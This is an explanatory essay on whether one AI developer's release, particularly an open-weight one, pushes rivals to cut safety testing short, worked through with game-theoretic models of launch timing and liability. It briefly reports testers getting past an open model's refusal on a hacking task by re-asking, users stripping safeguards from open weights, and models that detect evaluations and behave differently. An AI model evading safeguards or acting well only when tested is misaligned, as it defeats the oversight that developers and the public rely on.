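# Does one open AI release make rival developers launch sooner?

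## Releases, delays and the advantage of being first

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI compete to build the most capable AI models. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. The developer could start selling the model the day training ends, but it often waits weeks or months to test it and build safeguards against misuse. Waiting puts it at a disadvantage if a competitor is about to launch. A common worry in AI policy is therefore that one company's release may push others to cut their testing short, and that releasing a model for anyone to download may put the most pressure on them.

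### Restricted access, general launch and open weights

Under restricted access, a developer gives a model only to chosen users, such as security teams. In a general launch, any customer can use the model through the developer's own service, and the weights stay private. Anthropic did both with one underlying model on 9 November 2026. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and anyone can buy it, while organisations doing security or biomedical work must apply for Mythos 5.2.

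An open-weight release publishes a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A recent example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI first launched on its apps and programming interface on 23 October 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by 4 November, and they appeared as promised on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time.

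A developer can withdraw a model after a restricted or general launch. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In practice this meant disabling them for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The models had been on sale for three days, as Stan reported in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No such order could now retrieve Kimi K3.1 Pro, because other people have copies on their own machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the consequences in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor the copies, ban an abuser or patch a weakness. Safeguards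 on open models hardly hindered AISI's own tests. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past that by asking again.

Rivals can copy a model outright only if its weights are open. A rival of Moonshot can download the whole of Kimi K3.1 Pro, retrain it and offer the result to customers, within the terms of its licence, while a rival of Anthropic can pay to use Fable 5.2 and study its answers but cannot download the model. Such licence terms may not restrict rivals much. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, describes the licence for Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta published in October. Companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement, and products must display the words "Built with Muse". Lambert says that almost nobody complies with branding rules like this and that Meta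 will probably pursue only flagrant violations.

Developers of the best-known open models rarely publish their training data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models released with both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. A competitor can therefore adopt a finished model far more easily than it can learn how to make the next one.

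### What a delay buys and what it costs

A safety delay is a period when a developer holds back a usable model to test it or build safeguards. Companies also delay launches to wait for computing capacity or a better moment to announce, and outsiders can rarely tell which reason applied.

The most obvious reason to delay a release is to find out whether the safeguards work. In the weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic had the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff spend thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. Three days after launch, the government nevertheless came to believe that someone had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic also suspects that no developer can yet make a model perfectly resistant to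 such bypasses. If that is right, more testing can always find another one, so each developer has to decide when to stop, and competitors can influence that decision.

Developers need to build safeguards into an open-weight model before releasing it, because they can't fix the copies afterwards. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro for this reason. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's results from an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, less than the 90.5% solved by a version trained with that material but far more than the 33.3% solved by the previous model, Kimi K3. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and by its own count DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash already scored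 85.7%. A developer that sets its safeguards by this standard can relax them whenever a rival publishes a more dangerous model.

Reputation and liability are the other reasons to wait. A developer whose model does damage loses the trust of customers and regulators, and it may have to pay. Liability here means the share of the harm from an unsafe product that its maker pays for. Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $20 million in lost sales and prevent $50 million of expected harm to other people. The harm prevented is greater than the lost sales, but a developer that pays for 20% of the harm saves only $10 million by waiting, so it launches. At 60%, it saves $30 million and waits. Waiting saves the developer money overall only if it pays for more than 40% of the harm.

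A developer that delays a release can lose first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit that goes to whoever launches first. (Economists call the first firm to launch the leader and the second the follower.) Part of this advantage is attention. Lambert recounts that in October 2026 the American company Reflection and France's Mistral both announced scores for new open models, but Meta published the weights of a stronger model before either had released its own. A safety delay of the same length would have put them at the same disadvantage, whatever actually held them up. Investors also react to launches. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in its Hong Kong-listed rivals Zhipu and MiniMax had fallen 21.9% and 13.8% by midday.

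An earlier release also brings in customers sooner, along with data on how they use the model. A developer that runs its own service can see where the model fails and correct those failures in the next version. This benefit is smaller for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own machines send no usage data back to its developer.

Releasing a model first does not guarantee it the most users, because people also care about other things. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models win far more users than Chinese models of similar size and performance, even though the Chinese models usually come out first.

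### Two bakeries and their opening hours

Two bakeries on the same street must each choose whether to open at six or at eight. The table gives invented figures for each baker's daily earnings.

| | The other opens at eight | The other opens at six |
|---|---|---|
| You open at eight | €100 | €40 |
| You open at six | €90 | €70 |

If only one baker opens at six, the early trade doesn't quite cover the two extra hours of wages, and the baker who stays at eight loses regulars. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own choice, and there are two here. If both bakers open at eight, either would drop from €100 to €90 by switching, and if both open at six, either would drop from €70 to €40.

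The bakers stand for AI developers, and their opening hours for launch dates. In a waiting equilibrium, every developer delays because the others do, and in a rush equilibrium, every developer launches early because the others do. The bakers are each €30 a day worse off in the rush, and neither can get out of it alone.

Now suppose that a baker isn't sure when the one across the street will open, and let *p* be the chance that the other opens at six. Opening at eight then earns 100 − 60*p* euros on average and opening at six earns 90 − 20*p*, so six is the better choice when *p* is above one in four. A rumour that raises the baker's estimate of *p* above that level is enough to make six the better choice, even if the other bakery hasn't changed its hours.

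Changing one number removes the waiting equilibrium. If an office block opens nearby and its workers buy bread on the way in, a bakery that is the only one open at six now earns €120. When both plan to open at eight, each baker would gain by opening at six instead. A baker with no competitor would still open at eight, because the office workers would have nowhere else to go and would buy their bread later. She opens at six only because of the competition. This is preemption, which means moving earlier than one would alone in order to move before a rival.

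The comparison fails in two ways. Unlike bakers, who can go back to eight o'clock next week, Moonshot cannot unpublish its weights. The bakers also bear the burden of their early mornings themselves, whereas much of the harm from skipped testing falls on people who had no part in the decision.

### Fear, launch and open weights

People who say that a release "started a race" may mean quite different things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

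Fear of a rival's release may also speed launches, as developers shorten their testing before anyone has launched anything because they expect someone to. If this is the main effect, people blame a particular release for haste that came before it.

Once a developer has released a model, its rivals could either speed up or take more time. A rival may hurry to stop losing customers. Or it may reason that it can no longer be first, that a few more weeks will make little difference, and that it may as well finish testing.

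Unlike an ordinary launch, an open-weight release puts a lasting, cheap substitute on the market and gives rivals a model to build on. Competitors might then see no point in delaying their own launches. But the released model might also be too weak for the strongest developers to care about. Whether open weights affect rivals' timing can be measured.

### How far behind open models are

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, whose weights are private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open model on an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and the first closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The top closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American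 open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

This kind of lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier flagships on Raschka's list were further behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days and Kimi K3 by 95, though Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

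All of these may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. Figures from Amazon (2026) show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, Ergo 74.2% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 71.3%. On Amazon's in-house software tasks, which it keeps out of training, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi 58.6%. The second result is hard to dismiss because Amazon had reason to prefer a test that favoured its own model.

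Hacking ability matters most for many safety delays, and open models also lag closed ones by longer in this area. AISI found in mid-2026 that the leading open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts a newer model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model.

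The lag also sets a rough limit on how long a leader can wait without losing ground to open models. If a company launches the world's best model and holds back its successor, then by Raschka's figures nobody can download anything as good for about three months. After that somebody probably can, and the company starts to lose customers if it delays further. It can wait longer if it has a stronger private model, since the index counts only public ones. A company in the position of Mistral or Reflection has no such grace period, because a better open model is already out.

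An open model doesn't have to be the best to take business from rivals. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), and Mozilla believes that open and closed models are both good enough for tasks that would take under eight hours. Customers with such tasks can switch long before open models match the best closed ones.

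## How the fear of being second brings launches forward

Unlike the two bakers, who had only two opening hours to choose from, AI developers can launch on any day and watch each other while they decide. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out when two firms in that position would adopt a new technology. The longer a firm waits, the less the technology costs, but the firm that adopts first takes business from the other. The same reasoning applies to AI developers, who gain a better or safer model by waiting.

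### Leading, following and launching together

The argument in Hoppe (2002), *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, starts from the end of the race, when one firm has already launched. The other firm can no longer be first, so it picks the date that suits it best. That date is usually late and doesn't depend on when the leader launched. If the leader launches after that date, the follower launches at once.

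Each firm can therefore work out what it would earn for any launch date. The leader's payoff is what a firm earns by launching on that date while its rival follows later. The follower's payoff is what it earns if the rival launches on that date and it follows later. The joint payoff is what each earns if both launch on that date. Very early on, a firm earns more by following than by leading, because the technology is still expensive or the product still crude, but later it earns more by leading.

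Suppose firm A plans to launch first, on the date that would be most profitable for a leader. Firm B would earn more by leading than by following, so it plans to launch a day before A. A then plans to launch a day before B, and the planned date keeps moving earlier until leading earns no more than following. One firm launches on that date, and the other waits until the best date for a follower. If the firms are identical, each is equally likely to lead.

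Both firms end up with the same profit. If the leader still earned more than the follower, the follower would have launched just before it. The race thus removes the whole first-mover advantage, because the leader has to launch a worse product to be first. Economists call the extra profit from a favourable position a rent, hence the "rent equalization" of the title.

Jennifer Reinganum reached a different result in 1981. In her model, two firms commit to launch dates in advance, and the one that launches early earns more than the one that launches late. The late firm has little reason to jump ahead, because its rival would still launch on the planned date and jumping ahead would give it only a brief time alone on the market. In Fudenberg and Tirole's game, the rival sees the launch and postpones its own to the late date, so launching slightly earlier gives a firm a long time alone on the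 market. AI launches are public and developers can change their dates, so Fudenberg and Tirole's version fits them better.

### A race with numbers

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this kind of game to AI models. In the worked example, a model launched at date *t* has quality 1 − e^(−*t*), which rises quickly from 0 and then levels off near 1. Later income counts for less, so each firm's payoff is multiplied by e^(−0.1*t*), a discount rate of 0.1. The first firm to launch gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%. If they launch together, each gets half. The dates are in arbitrary units, which could be months or years.

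A firm with no rival would choose the launch date *t* that maximizes e^(−0.1*t*)(1 − e^(−*t*)). Waiting increases this value as long as quality is growing by more than 10% per unit of time, which it does until *t* = ln 11, or about 2.40. The model's quality is then 0.91. A follower faces the same choice with a smaller share of the market, so it also launches at 2.40 and earns 0.21.

| Date of the first launch | Launching first | Launching second, at 2.40 | Both launching on this date |
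|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2.40 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The payoffs from leading and following are equal at a launch date of about 0.38, so the undercutting stops there. (Tsay (2012), in *Preemption and rent equalization in the adoption of new technology*, showed that Fudenberg and Tirole's assumptions do not guarantee that such an equilibrium exists.) The leader launches a model of quality 0.32 at date 0.38, instead of one of quality 0.91 at date 2.40. Qi measures the harm from a release as the square of its shortfall in quality, so the race raises the harm from 0.008 to 0.47, a more than fiftyfold increase.

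Even a much smaller first-mover advantage would bring the launch forward a lot. If the first firm got only 51% of the market, the leader would launch at about 1.67. At 60% it would launch at 0.72, and at 90% it would launch at 0.08, when it would have hardly any product to sell.

### Only one of them rushes

Qi's claim that both firms launch at 0.38 is inconsistent with the example's own figures. Launching together at 0.38 earns each firm about 0.15, while a firm that lets its rival launch first and waits until 2.40 earns about 0.21. Qi gives 2.40 as the follower's best reply a few lines after stating that both launch early.

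Dutta, Lach and Rustichini (1993), in *Better Late Than Early*, studied a similar game in which quality improves with waiting. In the version that turns into a race, both firms try to launch on the date when launching first and launching second are equally profitable. By assumption, only one can succeed, and the other then launches later. Smirnov and Wait (2013), in *Innovation in a generalized timing game*, use a similar rule, under which a firm that loses the draw to launch first may reconsider. Without such a rule, two firms might launch on the same day by accident and both regret it.

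The correction makes the race look less harmful. Qi calculates the social value of the two releases as their total discounted quality minus the harm. With both releases at 0.38, the total is −0.59. With one at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, it is about +0.06. The best possible total is 0.71, so the race still destroys most of the value, but one of the two models reaches the public in good condition.

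The two-firm model predicts a gap between launches, whereas Qi expects rivals to launch almost simultaneously. The run of launches by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2025 therefore can't confirm the model, though Qi reads it as striking confirmation.

In this model, the leader launches earlier because its rival might launch first. The leader's launch does not speed up the follower, which launches at 2.40, the same time it would have launched with no competitor. So only the leader would cut a safety delay short, and it would do so before anyone had released anything. The basic model cannot explain a developer that skips its tests because a rival has just launched.

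The leader may not have to rush as much if its rival is slower. Suppose the rival improves its model at half the speed. The rival would not want to launch first until about 0.62, so the faster firm can keep working until just before then and still be first. Qi argues that a faster firm races harder, but the undercutting argument suggests the opposite, because the leader only has to launch before its rival would want to. A real developer could therefore gain a good deal of testing time by accurately estimating how far behind its rivals are.

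Hoppe reports that in Hendricks, *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, doubts about a rival's ability to innovate also delay the first launch and keep the race from using up the whole first-mover advantage. Hendricks also mentions a laboratory game in which, by similar backward reasoning, the first player should stop at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted a model in which players thought there was a small chance of facing someone who would not move first. Real developers may therefore undercut each other less than the theory predicts, although they have far more money at stake than the laboratory players did.

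Sometimes firms have no reason to race. Dutta and colleagues found a second kind of outcome, in which the later firm earns more because it sells a better product to customers who care about quality. The early firm then launches on the date it prefers, and no rival tries to launch before it. Hoppe describes similar cases in which the follower learns from the leader's experience whether the technology is any good. In AI, this would require customers to switch easily to whichever model is best. Qi's 70% figure relies on the assumption that they mostly don't.

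### When both could afford to wait

Both firms in the example would be better off agreeing to launch together at 2.40, when each would earn 0.36. Fudenberg and Tirole found that a late joint launch can be an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. Specifically, a firm must never earn more by leading on an earlier date than by launching with its rival on the best joint date.

Qi's example fails this test. A firm that launches just before 2.40 takes 70% of the market and earns 0.50, well above 0.36. Launching first earns more than the joint launch from about 0.81 onwards, so the plan to wait would fail long before 2.40. With any share above half, a firm could still gain by launching a moment early, because in this model a lead of one minute wins as many customers as a lead of one year.

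That is hard to believe of a real market. In Fudenberg and Tirole's own model, the leader earns extra profit only while it is the only adopter. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2011) point out in *Characterizing Coordination in Investment Timing* that once the market has reached the point at which a follower would want to invest anyway, one firm's investment immediately triggers the other's, so the two in effect invest together and the leader is never the only adopter.

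If the rival can answer a launch at once and so keep half the market, the late joint launch becomes an equilibrium. From about date 0.61 the rival would answer, because it would rather have half the market immediately than 30% at date 2.40. A firm that tries to lead after 0.61 therefore gets only half the market, with a less finished model than if it had waited. Before 0.61 the rival would not answer at once, but the model would be so crude that leading earns at most 0.30. Neither option earns more than the 0.36 from the late joint launch.

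A developer delaying a launch for safety reasons could plausibly launch within days if a rival did. The faster each developer can respond, the less its rival gains by launching first.

But the quick response that keeps both firms waiting would also cut the second firm's testing short if the first launched early. If one firm does launch at date 1, its rival now launches at date 1 too, instead of at 2.40. The early race also remains an equilibrium, so quick imitation lets both firms wait but doesn't guarantee that they will. Smirnov and Wait report that Fudenberg and Tirole thought firms would naturally settle on the outcome that is better for both.

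### Three or more developers

More than two companies are building advanced AI models, and Qi says extra competitors make the race worse. In the version with several firms, the leader still gets 70% and the others split the remaining 30% equally. Each new competitor shrinks a follower's share, so being second looks worse and the first launch comes earlier. With three firms, the first launch moves from 0.38 to about 0.17.

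Under this rule, a firm does equally well whether it comes second or third. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, assume instead that profits fall with each additional firm in the market, which gives firms a reason to race for second place too. Like Fudenberg and Tirole, they also assume that the cost of entering falls over time.

In one of their numerical examples, a firm alone in the market earns 440 per unit of time, two firms earn 300 each and three earn 150 each. With only two firms, the first enters at about 10.1 and the second at 13.0. Adding a third firm brings the second entry forward to 11.0, because neither follower wants to be last. The leader would then have so little time alone that entering early is no longer worth the cost, so the first entry is delayed to 11.0 as well. The first two firms therefore enter together, and the third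 follows at 15.9.

So an extra competitor makes the first launch later and the second one earlier. This result depends on how profitable second place is. If two firms earn only 240 each instead of 300, the launches spread out again, to about 10.5, 12.4 and 15.9. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler prove more generally that launches cluster when the profits from successive places are close enough together. Smirnov and Wait, summarising related work by the same two economists, say that the delay does not always rise or always fall as the number of firms grows.

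Neither company in this example provoked the other, though a newspaper reader who saw them launch on the same day would probably think one had. Each was trying to avoid coming third and would have launched then whatever the other had announced that morning. Clusters like the one in November 2025 are therefore poor evidence that releases trigger releases. A chain reaction could produce them, but so could several developers having the same fear at the same time.

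### A catastrophe that everyone shares

This leaves out the risk that a launch goes badly wrong for the developers themselves. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a worse possible disaster need not make developers more careful when they are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of mental work that people can.

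Tan's race has two players, which could be companies or countries. Launching costs *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S*, assumed to be close to zero. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, no matter who launched. The payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Leading therefore beats following whenever *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is.

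Suppose that launching costs 10, the system is 80% likely to be safe, each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets none of the prize. Leading is then better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the leader's expected value is positive only if the prize is worth more than 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". With a prize of 30, the leader expects to lose 26 and the follower expects to lose 40, so each player would rather launch at a loss than follow. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the region widens, because the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 112.5.

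The algebra is right, but it compares only leading and following, and leaves out the case where nobody launches, which is worth 0. A player who is sure that the rival will hold back will therefore wait, because launching would yield −26. This is again Fudenberg and Tirole's condition for a late joint launch, and a large shared catastrophe makes it easier to meet.

Tan leaves this out deliberately because he argues that the race has already begun and each player must assume the other will accelerate. He contrasts his result with a 2025 finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the first-mover advantage. His comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much his result depends on the assumption. In a nuclear standoff, he writes, waiting means survival, and a bigger disaster does discourage a first strike. With the numbers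 above, his formula for that case gives a threshold of 62.5, the same as for an AGI developer whose rival is willing to wait.

Most developers, like the bakers, can't be sure what their rival will do. Let *p* be the chance that the rival launches if the developer waits. The expected loss is then 40*p* from waiting and 26 from launching, so waiting is better as long as *p* is below 65%. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, waiting is better as long as *p* is below 82.5%. A worse catastrophe therefore gives a developer more reason to wait, unless the developer is certain that the rival will launch, in which case its size makes no difference.

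Tan's result also requires the rival to be right behind, because only then is the cancellation exact. If the rival needs another month, waiting gives it a month of extra safety work. If that work raises the chance of a safe system from 80% to 82%, the rival's expected loss falls from 40 to 36, and the prize must be worth 17.5 rather than 12.5 for launching now to make sense.

The model also assumes that the developers are equally safe. When Tan relaxes this assumption, he finds that a developer who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, which he calls the saviour premium. If the loss from a catastrophe is set at 200, a developer who puts its own chance of success at 85% and its rival's at 80% would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. A developer who puts its own chance at 75% and its rival's at 80% has a reason to hold back, and would launch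 only if the prize were worth at least about 27. Few developers are likely to see themselves as the less safe one, though, and two developers who each believe they are safer will both hurry.

Finally, the catastrophe has to hit both players equally. This fits human extinction fairly well but not most accidents with today's models. When someone misuses a model to attack a hospital, neither developer counts the full damage to outsiders, and any liability falls on the company that launched. That liability lowers only the leader's payoff, so it does not cancel out. In Tan's example, a private penalty of 50 for an unsafe launch doubles the prize needed to make leading worthwhile, from 12.5 to 25.

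## When a rival's launch turns waiting into rushing

In the basic game of launch dates, a rival's launch does not make the follower hurry. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a simpler game in which a rival's launch can make the other firm hurry, make it wait, or have no effect, depending on the numbers assumed.

### Launch now or test first

Two firms each have a finished AI model that may be unsafe. In the first of two periods, both firms decide at the same time whether to launch or hold their model back for testing. A firm that held back decides in the second period whether to launch, knowing its own test results and, if its rival launched, whether that launch caused a disaster. An unsafe model always causes a disaster in the period when it launches. The firm then pays its liability, withdraws the model and earns nothing more.

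Choi and colleagues set the earnings of a firm that has the market to itself with a safe model at 1 per period, and express every other sum in that unit. Two firms selling at the same time each get half the customers, so each pays half the liability if its model is unsafe. If one firm launches alone and its model is safe, its first-mover advantage lets it keep a share *k* of the market, greater than one half, when the other arrives in the second period.

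The two risks are also correlated because developers build their models in similar ways. If one model is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe. A correlation of 0 means the risks are independent, and a correlation of 1 means both models are safe or both are unsafe.

This example uses Choi and colleagues' formulas with invented numbers. Suppose that each model has a 20% chance of being unsafe, the liability is 5, the correlation is 0.5, both periods count equally, and testing catches every unsafe model. There is then a 72% chance that both models are safe, a 12% chance that both are unsafe, and an 8% chance for each firm that only its model is safe. A firm with no competitor would test first, because that earns 0.8 on average, while launching at once earns 0.6.

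With a competitor and *k* = 0.7, each firm's average earnings over the two periods are:

| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.44 | 0.296 |
| You launch | 0.384 | 0.34 |

If both firms wait, each earns 0.5 when both models are safe and 1 when only its own is, for an average of 0.44. If both launch, a firm with a safe model earns 1 over the two periods, or 1.5 if its rival's model fails and leaves the market. It loses 2.5 if its own model fails, so the average is 0.34. A firm that launches alone earns 1.7 if both models are safe and 2 if only its own is, but loses the full 5 if its model is unsafe, for an average of 0.384. A firm that waits while its rival launches gets 30% of one period's market if both models are safe and all of it if only its own is, for an average of 0.296.

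A firm that expects its rival to wait should wait too, since 0.44 is more than 0.384. If the rival is sure to launch, the firm should launch, since 0.34 is more than 0.296. As with the two bakeries, there is one equilibrium where both firms wait and another where both rush, and both do better when they wait. A firm that isn't sure what its rival will do should launch if it thinks the chance of a rival launch is above 56%.

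### Three ranges

Choi and colleagues define two incentives to launch early. The preemption incentive is what a firm gains by launching when its rival waits, which here is 0.384 − 0.44, or −0.056. The fear of missing out is what a firm gains by launching when its rival launches too, which is 0.34 − 0.296, or +0.044.

Each incentive is a gain minus a loss. The gain comes from not being second, which matters only if both models are safe, because otherwise the firms never share the second-period market. It equals the chance that both are safe times the amount by which *k* exceeds one half, which here is 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144. The loss comes from launching an untested model, which on average costs more in liability than it earns in the first period. It is 0.2 for a firm launching alone and 0.1 for each firm if both launch.

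The better choice depends on how the gain compares with these two losses. If the gain is below 0.1, waiting is better whatever the rival does. Between 0.1 and 0.2, a firm does best to copy its rival, so both waiting and both launching are equilibria. Above 0.2, launching is better whatever the rival does, although both firms would earn more if both waited. With these numbers, the middle range covers values of *k* from about 0.64 to about 0.78. In every row below, each firm earns 0.44 if both wait and 0.34 if both launch.

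| First launcher's share, *k* | Launching while the rival waits | Waiting while the rival launches | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.312 | 0.368 | Both wait |
| 0.7 | 0.384 | 0.296 | Both wait or both launch |
| 0.8 | 0.456 | 0.224 | Both launch |

A rival's launch can make a firm rush instead of wait only when the first launcher's share is in the middle range. If the first launcher gets a 60% share, a firm keeps testing even when it knows its rival will launch. If the first launcher gets 80%, the firm launches whether or not its rival does.

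Rushing can occur under more conditions when the two models' risks are correlated. If a rival's model turns out to be unsafe, the firm gets the whole market no matter who launched first, so launching first is worth more when the two models tend to be safe together. With a 65% share for the first launcher, waiting is always better if the risks are independent, but there are two equilibria if the correlation is 0.5.

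Some evidence suggests that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These figures support a positive correlation between models' dangerous flaws, but they are little help in estimating its size, because giving the same wrong answer in an exam is different from having the same dangerous flaw.

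### Half the customers, half the bill

In the perfect-testing case, a rival's launch encourages a firm to rush because it halves the firm's loss on an untested model. The firm has half as many customers in the first period and loses half as much if something goes wrong. The gain from not being second is 0.144 whether the rival waits or launches, so "fear of missing out" is a slightly misleading name for this effect.

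So whether a rival's launch turns waiting into rushing depends on whether liability shrinks with market share. It plausibly does for some harms, such as bad medical advice, because a model with half the users will give about half as much of it. But someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers needs access to only one model, and the company that supplied it may owe the same amount whether it has a tenth of the market or all of it.

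If each firm bears the full loss of 5 when its own model is unsafe, however many customers it has, launching alongside the rival yields −0.16 instead of 0.34, while waiting still yields 0.296. A rival's launch then gives the firm a reason to wait, because it halves the firm's revenue without reducing its risk. Even if the first firm to launch got an 80% share, only one of the two would launch early. Developers often delay models because of this sort of danger, such as help with hacking, so the loss-sharing that drives the rush may be weakest where safety delays matter most.

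Price competition has a similar effect. In an appendix, Choi and colleagues assume that competing firms earn less per customer than a lone firm, and this weakens both incentives to launch early. In the worked case with *k* = 0.7, a 10% cut in profit per customer is enough to remove the rush equilibrium, because a firm whose rival launches then gets a payoff of 0.264 from launching and 0.274 from waiting.

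### A rival with a little less to lose

In the middle range, a firm that launches while its rival waits earns 0.384, less than the 0.44 it could have had. If the two firms are identical, it is hard to see why either would launch first except by mistake or from fear of the other.

Real developers differ, and even a small difference can be enough to end the waiting. Suppose one firm expects to pay 4.7 for an unsafe model and the other still expects to pay 5. The first firm now earns 0.444 by launching alone, slightly more than the 0.44 from waiting, and it also does better by launching if its rival launches, so it will launch in any case. The second firm knows this, so it launches too and earns 0.34. Waiting is no longer an equilibrium, although the second firm's own costs and risks have not changed.

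The same thing would happen if one firm thought its model a little safer or cared a little less about its reputation. Having more developers makes it more likely that one of them is like this, but Choi and colleagues model only two firms, so they do not work out how far the effect would spread.

### When a rival's launch is the better test

Real tests can miss bad behaviour, because a model that behaves well only during testing will pass. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

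Poor tests weaken the case for waiting, because a delay then reveals less. In the worked case with a correlation of 0.5 and *k* = 0.7, if testing catches only three in four unsafe models, each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.44 when both wait, because some unsafe models pass and reach the market in the second period. Each firm then does better by launching, whatever its rival does. Both firms also prefer launching together, which earns each of them 0.34, to waiting together. In this model, a launch always reveals whether a product is unsafe, and the firm can then withdraw it, though people harmed before the withdrawal might have preferred that the firms wait.

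But a firm can skip that test if its rival is about to run it. Suppose the two risks are perfectly correlated, so the rival's launch reveals everything about the firm's own model. As before, the chance of being unsafe is 20%, the liability is 5 and the test catches three in four. The first launcher's share is 0.6.

| | The rival waits | The rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.18 | 0.32 |
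| You launch | 0.28 | 0.30 |

Each firm's best reply is now to launch if its rival waits and to wait if its rival launches, the reverse of the first table. A firm that waits while its rival launches never pays liability, because it enters only if the rival's model has proved safe, but it accepts 40% of the market for one period. One firm therefore launches and the other waits, so the launch delays the second firm.

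This only works if a firm loses little by launching late. At a *k* of 0.7, the watching firm would get 0.24 instead of 0.32, which is less than the 0.30 it could earn by launching too. The rival's launch must also be better evidence than the firm's own test. Choi and colleagues check this by asking whether a firm whose model has passed its test would still launch after seeing the rival's model fail. With a liability of 5, launching makes sense only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below one in six, or about 17%. At a correlation of 0.5 and with a test that catches 75% of unsafe models, the firm puts that chance at 27% after its own model passes and the rival's fails, so it stays out. With a test that catches 90%, the estimate is 13%, so the firm launches.

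Choi and colleagues prove that, when liability equals one period's profit, a rival's launch cannot persuade a firm to wait if the firm would trust its own clean test over the rival's failure. A firm that would launch if its rival waited will also launch if its rival launches. Good tests therefore remove the reason to watch the rival, so a rival's launch can speed up the firm's own launch but not delay it.

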